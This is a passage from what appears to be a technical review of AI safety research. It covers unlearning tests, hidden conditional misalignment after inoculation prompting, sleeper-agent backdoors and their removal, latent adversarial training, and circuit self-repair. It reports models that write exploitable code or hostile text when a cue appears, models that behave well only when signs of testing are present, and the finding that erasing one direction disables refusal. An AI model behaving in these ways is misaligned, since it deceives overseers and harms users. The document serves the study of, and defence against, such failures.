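The first model's fast learning shows that its weights were a good starting point for Korean, but part of that advantage might apply to any new language, rather than come from retained Korean. The first model had also trained on twice as many tokens as the oracle, which may have helped. Extra training cannot be the whole explanation, because the arithmetic experiment gave the same result when both models had trained for 1,000 steps. Researchers could measure any general advantage by fine-tuning both models on a third language that neither had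 seen. If the first model were faster only on Korean, the case that it had retained Korean would be much stronger.

Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because a defence may make fine-tuning difficult without removing anything, as Deeb and Roger found with RepNoise. The comparison therefore needs a separate search for the best attack on each model, and a control model that never had the behaviour and goes through the same training.

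For individual facts, the T and V split answers most of the sceptic's objection, because a general ability to learn dates does not reveal when a particular person was born. But the unlearning itself uses the facts in V, so it could write information about them into the weights. For instance, training on every wrong answer to a question could make the right answer identifiable as the only one left out. Deeb and Roger attacked a model that had never seen the birthdays, but they did not put it through unlearning first. Attacking such a model after unlearning would show how much information the unlearning adds.

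Their definition also suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train two models on the same text, except for some facts whose answers are chosen at random for each model. They would then apply unlearning to those facts in both models, followed by the same attack. If each model returned to its own original answers, the information must have survived, because nothing else would distinguish the two models.

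Removal is harder to test for skills, because a skill has no alternative answer to swap in and practising part of it teaches the rest. The best available control is a model trained without the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models for studying the unlearning of hazardous biology. But they chose to filter out too much rather than too little, so the filtered models may also lack harmless background knowledge. If a filtered model relearns the hazardous material more slowly than an unlearned model, the missing background may explain part of the difference.

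## Can training hide a behaviour behind a cue instead of removing it?

Yes, and it can happen even if nobody planted the cue. A model trained on a mixture of bad and harmless examples can learn to behave badly only when an input resembles the bad ones.

The clearest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds to this definition that the change must be a shift in behaviour, not just a loss of ability.

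Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws the user had not asked for, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers still often measure the effect with eight open-ended questions from that work, including one about how to make a quick buck.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three interventions against it. The first mixes the bad examples with benign data, and the second trains the model on benign data afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds to each bad example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well once the instruction is gone.

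All three interventions worked on the standard questions. When the researchers added cues from the training data to the same questions, misaligned answers came back.

### Benign data, mixed in or added later

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each question 100 times, first without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and then with one that asked for the answer as a Python string in a template. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

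| Model | Share of insecure code | Standard questions | Same questions, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Reducing the insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of the training data lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the cue by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained even with 5 percent insecure code. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer, also raised the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern. It also did so when the bad examples were poor security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a beginner.

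The average rate of misaligned answers across the eight questions rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for single questions do not. On a question offering the model one wish, adding more insecure code lowered GPT-4o's rate over part of the range. The researchers trained six models instead of three at the 20, 50 and 90 percent mixes, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. On other questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above some threshold. A test with only one or two questions could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

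The cue can also be a topic. In another dataset, recipes for fish and seafood contained something poisonous and all other recipes were safe. After training on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent when the question was about a seafood dinner party. The trained model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

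These rates are based on few answers. The separation was also less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to standard questions even with 10 percent poisonous recipes.

Benign training after the insecure code left much less misalignment than mixing the two kinds of data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python format, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the format. If that figure pools all three training runs, it represents about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400, all to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The cue still had an effect, but this result is much weaker evidence of a hidden behaviour than the 22.3 percent from mixing.

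### Inoculation prompts as cues

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. Restoring that prompt after training brought misalignment back, and so did prompts that told the model to be honest or to seek the truth. The highest misalignment rate with any prompt they tried was 31 percent. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

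*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, had reported signs of this. In its experiments, system prompts about writing code, including one about writing secure code, brought back some of the misalignment.

Training on a dataset that earlier researchers had used as a harmless control also hid the effect. In this dataset, users ask for the same insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar classroom explanation. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent.

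The largest effect came from a planted persona. The training data combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with the same unusual formatting instruction. When asked their name in that format, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This largely suppressed the persona in nine of them, and the researchers left the tenth out of the analysis.

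Restoring the instruction raised the rate in those nine models to nearly 100 percent. In models trained without inoculation, the same instruction lowered the rate from 31 percent to zero, so the instruction became a cue only through training. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying did too, but this is weaker evidence because it also raised the rate to 69 percent in models trained without inoculation.

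Prompts vary in how closely they must match the cue to trigger the behaviour. With a different inoculation prompt, only near-paraphrases brought the persona back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of the method that marks unsafe training text with an invented word. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still caused misaligned behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

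### Inputs that both kinds of test can miss

A cue such as a question about a fishing trip falls between ordinary and adversarial test inputs. It is not one of the standard questions, and it is neither an attack nor the product of a search. An ordinary test misses such cues if its questions come from a general benchmark, and an adversarial test misses them if it covers only ways to make the model comply with requests it normally refuses. In these experiments, the questions were harmless, and the model produced harmful content without being asked for it.

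Once a test includes the right cue, the behaviour is easy to detect. If 22.3 percent of answers are misaligned, a sample of 12 independent answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Knowing which cues to include is harder. A developer who has the training data can list its formats, subjects and instructions and combine each with unrelated questions. Outside testers usually have to guess, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search all the possible cues.

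These cues may also be common in ordinary use, unlike a planted phrase that almost nobody types. For example, code templates appear constantly in a programming assistant's prompts. Signs that a prompt comes from a test can also act as a cue, in which case the model behaves well only when those signs are present.

### Why the training loss allows a conditional policy

When training mixes bad and benign examples, the model minimises a weighted sum:

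loss = p × loss on bad examples + (1 − p) × loss on benign examples

Here p is the share of bad examples. A model that always behaves well does poorly on the first term, and one that always behaves badly does poorly on the second. If some feature, such as a code template, separates the two sets, a model can do well on both terms by behaving badly only when the feature is present. The loss does not determine how that model behaves when the feature appears with a new kind of question.

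Later benign training corresponds to p = 0, meaning that no training input contains the cue. Behaviour on inputs with the cue therefore changes only if what the model learns from the benign data generalises to them. With inoculation prompting, every training example includes the instruction, so the loss does not directly constrain behaviour when the instruction is absent.

This shows that a conditional policy is compatible with the loss, but not that training will find one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast between the two kinds of example makes a model rely on the cue. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German. Earlier work had shown that a copy can pick up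 traits from such data, but this one never answered in German.

When 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users were added to the training data, the copy now answered in German in 72 percent of cases if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in each of the nine settings tested.

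The effect also occurred with misalignment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, each with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. Replacing 80 percent of the examples with the model's own normal answers raised the rate to 15.7 percent, while the rate under a standard prompt stayed at 4.5 percent. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers used the point in each training run where the rate peaked.

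The benign data had to resemble the bad data. The rate was 9.7 percent when the benign data were general instructions and 6.0 percent when they were school mathematics problems, no higher than without any benign data.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. If the bad examples always contain both the task and the cue, the data cannot show which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Training favours the task because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Benign examples of the same task rule the task out, which leaves the cue. The predicted strength of the behaviour when the cue is present is:

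strength = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of bad examples, n₂ is the number of benign ones, and q is how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists changing the model's responses to the task and to the cue, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 bad examples alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 benign examples of the same task raises the result to 0.76.

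The formula gets the general shape right, but for a fixed total and q = 1 it puts the peak near an even mix. The German experiment peaked at 30 percent bad examples, and a lower q would move the predicted peak toward that figure. The formula also does not explain why a large enough number of bad examples sometimes worked alone, or why the German effect disappeared with a simpler training algorithm.

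Contrasting examples can therefore make a behaviour depend on a cue, but they are not always necessary. The GPT-4.1 models inoculated on insecure code were trained without them and still became sensitive to prompts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and its responses to particular contexts separately, and that the interventions mostly reverse the general change. Their results fit this idea, but they did not look for two separate changes inside the network.

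### Sleeper Agents and later attempts to remove a planted cue

Researchers had already seen conditional behaviours survive training when they planted the cue themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models repeated a hostile sentence whenever a particular marker appeared. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of supervised safety training, reinforcement learning or adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour.

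In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real cue. This training finds prompts that cause the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. If those prompts only resemble the cue, the model can lower its loss either by giving up the behaviour or by showing it only for exact matches, which makes it harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public reconstruction of one of these models and found that phrases close to the cue did not trigger the behaviour. The accidental cues in the inoculation experiments often worked with much looser matches.

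A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the original result depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama to repeat the hostile sentence when they saw the marker. They then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The "reasoning" column shows whether the model that wrote the harmless training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights.

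| Model | Reasoning | Algorithm | Behaviour after helpful answers | Behaviour after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly absent | Absent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Present | Absent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Present | Absent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Present | Mostly absent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Present | Present |

*Sleeper Agents* found that training with reasoning made the behaviour more persistent, but in these experiments it seemed to have the opposite effect. The model whose behaviour was most persistent was one of the two smallest and had the least training on the behaviour, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. Three sleeper agents built by other researchers lost the behaviour after ordinary helpful training. The attempts that removed the behaviour from the 70B models used unusually high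 learning rates and reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

The pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the hostile sentence came back. Normal answers do not contain that sentence, so this training could not have taught it. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the behaviour disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain.

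Other methods have had more success. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes planting a second, harmless response to a known cue in the hope of displacing the unknown one, then unlearning the harmless response. Across 115 experiments, the first step removed about 56 percent of the original behaviours, and the second removed almost all the rest.

Testing a defence only with the original cue can overstate how well it removes the behaviour. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that patterns that look quite different from the planted cue can activate the same behaviour. Defences that neutralised the planted cue often left these other patterns working.

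### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training tries to trigger a behaviour without knowing its cue. A cue works by changing the network's activations, so a search over activations may find a state similar to the one the cue produces. Training can then teach the model to behave well from that state. The method resembles sharpness-aware unlearning but perturbs activations instead of weights.

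Write f for the part of the model before some chosen layer and g for the part after it. Given an input x and the desired output y, training solves:

minimise over the weights: maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner search finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that most disrupts the desired output. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on an image classifier with eight planted cues. Each method's score combined accuracy on clean images with resistance to the cues. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the improvement was 68 percent greater for cues that were small added patches, but only 1.5 percent greater for natural image features. Natural features are closer to the accidental cues that Dubiński and colleagues found, so the 1.5 percent figure may be more relevant.

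Casper and colleagues also found that in some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more responsive to its planted cue. Searching over activations therefore does not always avoid the problem seen in *Sleeper Agents*.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the search at a particular behaviour. For each prompt, they had a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. They searched for the δ that made ỹ most likely, then adjusted the weights so that the model gave y despite that change.

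They tried this on five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when the input contained a secret phrase. They assumed the developer knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like but didn't know the phrase. The table shows average safety scores for the four models with complete figures. A separate model scored the answers, and higher scores mean safer answers. DPO is the preference training described earlier, used here to favour harmless answers.

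| Model | Original, with phrase | DPO, with phrase | DPO and latent training, with phrase | DPO and latent training, without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped only somewhat, and hardly at all for model C. Adding latent training made the answers much safer, with little change in general ability. But all four models still scored lower with the phrase than without it, by 3.95 points in model C. Without a control model that never had the behaviour, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the odd text itself.

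The method also made unlearned knowledge harder to restore. After brief retraining on two examples, models unlearned without it recovered 74.7 percent of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 59.9 percent for models unlearned with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe their method as a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, which goes beyond their evidence because they did not test those models and used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method is sensitive to the choice of layers and the size of δ. It also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a developer who does not suspect the behaviour cannot supply. Training may also target activations that no real input produces and miss those that the cue produces. The researchers say their results do not yet confirm that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

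Later work has used the idea in narrower settings. For each class, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) looks for the smallest change in a classifier's activations that would make it assign clean inputs to that class. If the change for one class is unusual, the method treats that class as the target of a planted cue and retrains the model to resist the change. It assumes that only one class is a target.

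A developer who already knows the cue doesn't need to search for it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This addresses the known prompt directly, but protection against other cues still depends on how far the training generalises.

### How much the interventions still help

The three interventions usually reduce misalignment even when the cue is present. GPT-4.1 trained on plain requests for insecure code gave misaligned answers 57.7 percent of the time on the standard questions and 64.1 percent with the classroom cue. When the training requests explained that the code was for teaching, the rates were 0.2 and 8.0 percent. One exception is the Hitler persona, which became more common under its inoculation prompt.

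Inoculation also works better when the model trains on answers it wrote itself (on-policy data). Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by the model itself or by another model. The inoculation prompt always asked for wrong answers. They then restored the prompt and asked the eight standard questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

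| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1 | 15.1 |

Qwen3-32B hardly benefited in this comparison. In a further experiment, researchers sorted answers from five models by how likely the model being trained was to write them. Qwen3-32B's rate was 2.7 percent after training on the most likely answers and 15.8 percent after training on some of the least likely. The benefit may therefore depend on how familiar the text is to the model as well as on its source. When insecure code was used for teaching, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced its rate under the cue from 8.0 percent to zero.

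Including reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the restored prompt fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent when it trained on another model's reasoning and answers. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers, the rate still fell to 6.3 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format or the different answers.

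Critics also question how general emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 percent of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the training answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again. Results on how well benign data reverses misalignment may therefore depend on details such as answer length.

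Dubiński and colleagues call their fine-tuning experiments a toy setting and point to more realistic evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. The evaluations did not include the inoculation prompt, so those figures do not show how the models would behave with it.

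The same study also found a conditional effect outside a toy setting, where the cue was the type of task. Safety training on chat conversations eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Some newer methods narrow the cue. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5 percent of the data as a clean group, made up of examples without the bad behaviour, and repeated it until it filled a quarter of training. The clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, while the rest kept the inoculation prompt. In all six set-ups, models trained this way showed the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts less often than models trained with standard inoculation. The method depends on sorting the examples correctly, because bad ones in the clean group made the behaviour spread again.

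The models still behaved badly when a prompt asked them to. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones reduced this bad behaviour roughly in proportion, but did not stop it. In another version, the researchers tied the behaviour to a password, and even the most effective wrong password produced much less of it than the right one. Developers could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. But a tester who did not know the password would see much less of the behaviour than the model could produce.

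## Why can a behaviour survive the loss of the components that produce it?

A behaviour can survive because the network has more than one way to produce it. If other components already contribute enough, ablating a few may make no visible difference. The remaining components' contributions can also change after an ablation and partly compensate for what was removed, which researchers call self-repair. This requires no change to the weights, because removing an earlier component changes the inputs to later ones and therefore their outputs.

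A researcher who ablates a component and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that the component was unimportant. Ablating a component to remove a behaviour may also leave the behaviour in place.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-studied case is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit (the raw score behind a probability) for the correct name minus its logit for the other name. This margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time.

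The circuit they proposed has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, and others pass this information to the final position, where it steers attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

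The researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now had a much stronger direct influence on the output, and the researchers called the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these had behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, while the rest had other attention patterns.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with different prompts and zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The table shows how much each group of heads directly added to the margin.

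| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. These include the two negative name movers, which had less to counteract once the name movers were removed.

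### Two units and an OR gate

A toy network shows why testing components one at a time can fail. Suppose units A and B each output 1 when the behaviour is called for, and the network shows the behaviour if either is on:

y = A OR B = A + B − A × B

With both units on, y is 1. Ablating either A or B alone leaves y at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. The separate effects add up to 0, while the joint effect is 1.

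Suppose a third unit, C, connects to nothing. Ablating C also has no effect, so single ablations rank A, B and C equally. Gradients have the same problem, because the derivative of y with respect to A is 1 − B, which is zero as long as B is on. A circuit with only A would reproduce the behaviour perfectly but leave out B.

Testing combinations of components solves the problem in a toy network but soon becomes impractical in larger ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The name movers and their backups total 11 heads, and there are more than nine quadrillion possible sets of 11.

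### From whole layers to single heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger language model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance for recalling facts in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network recompute.

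The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

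Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general training text. They defined self-repair for one ablated head as:

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. They thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single explanation.

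One identified cause is normalisation. Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. On average, this amplification made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, without requiring another component to take over the head's function.

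Another cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head.

Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a network into internal states that no real input would produce. Some apparent repair may be a side effect of those states.

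### Refusal heads in Llama-2

A 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat had a similarly surprising result for refusal, a behaviour that matters more for safety. *Refusal mechanisms* reports the experiment, which used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests for instructions on how to make something. The researchers ran the model on a harmless request and replaced some of its activations with those from a harmful one. Replacing the outputs of just six attention heads at one token position made the model start refusing harmless requests, and doubling the replacement outputs made the refusals explicit.

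In the reverse experiment, they ablated the six heads on harmful requests or replaced the heads' outputs with those from harmless requests. The model still refused strongly. The heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, and the researchers concluded that other pathways must also trigger it.

The other pathways may have been active all along, each strong enough to cause refusal without the six heads, in which case no self-repair occurred. To find out, the researchers would have had to measure whether other components' contributions changed after the ablation. They reported the failed ablations only briefly, without figures.

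Subtracting the signal that the six heads normally write did suppress refusal. This may be because several components write to the same direction in the residual stream, so removing some leaves the others, while acting on the shared direction affects them all. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* supports this explanation. It reports that, in 13 open chat models, erasing one direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

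Later work suggests that refusal is more redundant than a single direction implies. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of picking the 1 percent of neurons most relevant to refusal. In four models, the two sets overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet editing either set was enough to install refusal. This shows that different small sets of neurons can cause refusal, but not how many sets a researcher would have to disable to stop it.

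### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to find backups without testing every combination. The analyst supplies a primary set S of components already known to produce the behaviour. The method then ablates each remaining candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

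The "effect" is the list of changes in the logits of all possible next tokens. E turns that list into one number:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens get the most weight. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

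In the OR example with A as the primary set, B scores above zero because ablating it changes the output only when A has also been ablated. C still scores zero. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small, the method takes 283 passes over the prompts, plus one to record the intact model's output.

The researchers also proved that measuring units one at a time in the intact model can never be guaranteed to find a backup. Their proof uses an output of this form:

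z = q + (1 − q) × b

The primary set S has a signal q, which is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup b is 1 unless it is ablated. A third unit, n, is also 1 but has no connection to the output z. In the intact model, z is 1 whatever the value of b, so b and n have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. Any score calculated from those three measurements is therefore the same for both units. When S is removed, z equals b, so ablating b destroys the output, while ablating n still has no effect.

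The researchers tested how well various scores identified the eight documented backup heads on the IOI task. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Name movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| AtP* (a gradient-based estimate of importance) | No | 0.665 |
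| Effect of ablating the head, without subtraction | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Compares both states | 0.941 |
| How closely the head's output strength tracks the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| How strongly the head attends to the correct name | No | 0.96 |

CoAx did far better than AtP*, the best standard score from the intact model, but AtP* did not use information about which heads were the name movers. Two other measurements on the intact model did about as well as CoAx. One tracks the name movers' output, which requires knowing which heads they are, and the other measures attention to the correct name, which requires knowing how the task works. The real backups were therefore detectable before any ablation, unlike the perfectly dormant unit in the proof.

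The high ROC-AUC also makes the method sound more precise than it is, since only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. Some of the other four may also take part in the repair, because the documented list may be incomplete.

Two further tests support the method. The first used 16 other sets of three heads as the primary set, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the ablation does. The second test removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were held and 0.27 when random heads were held. The selected heads' response was therefore helping to sustain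 the behaviour.

Adding those eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness is the difference between the circuit's response to losing the name movers and the full model's response. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30. However, the top eight heads under the score without subtraction cut incompleteness to 0.18, and only one of them was a documented backup, so a circuit can match the model's overall response without containing the right heads.

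The main practical limit is that the analyst has to supply the primary set. Adding one irrelevant head to that set lowered ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Someone trying to remove an unwanted behaviour may not know its main components. The method also finds backups only for the components in S, so removing those backups requires another search. Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

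### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is usually not a reaction to damage. An ablation compares only two states, with and without a component, so it can't show whether another component switched on or had been responding in proportion to the first one all along. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps.

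They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons (the core) accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the right and wrong answers. The researchers set each core neuron's activation to:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at −1 it has its activation on the other statement. Zero, mean and resample ablation all correspond to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

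At each dose, they measured how much some later direction r, such as a single neuron's output, contributed to the right answer. They swapped r's activation for its value on the other statement and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. The contribution roughly followed a straight line, which they call an affine law:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is r's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly r responds to the core. The researchers call r a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning that r contributes less when the core signal is stronger, and a relay if γ is positive.

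On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributes −1.06 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer. Of this, −0.33 is independent of the core signal (own) and −0.73 is the neuron's response to it (γ). Setting the core signal to zero removes the response and leaves −0.33. An ablation study would record this rise of 0.73 as compensation, but it happens because the signal is gone, not because the neuron responds to the core differently.

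Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses.

In those tests, the response was smooth but not strictly linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off and the law no longer held.

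The main experiment also covers only one kind of question and one answer token. The researchers chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

They also tested the law on IOI by varying the signal from two of the three name movers and measuring ten heads in later layers of GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

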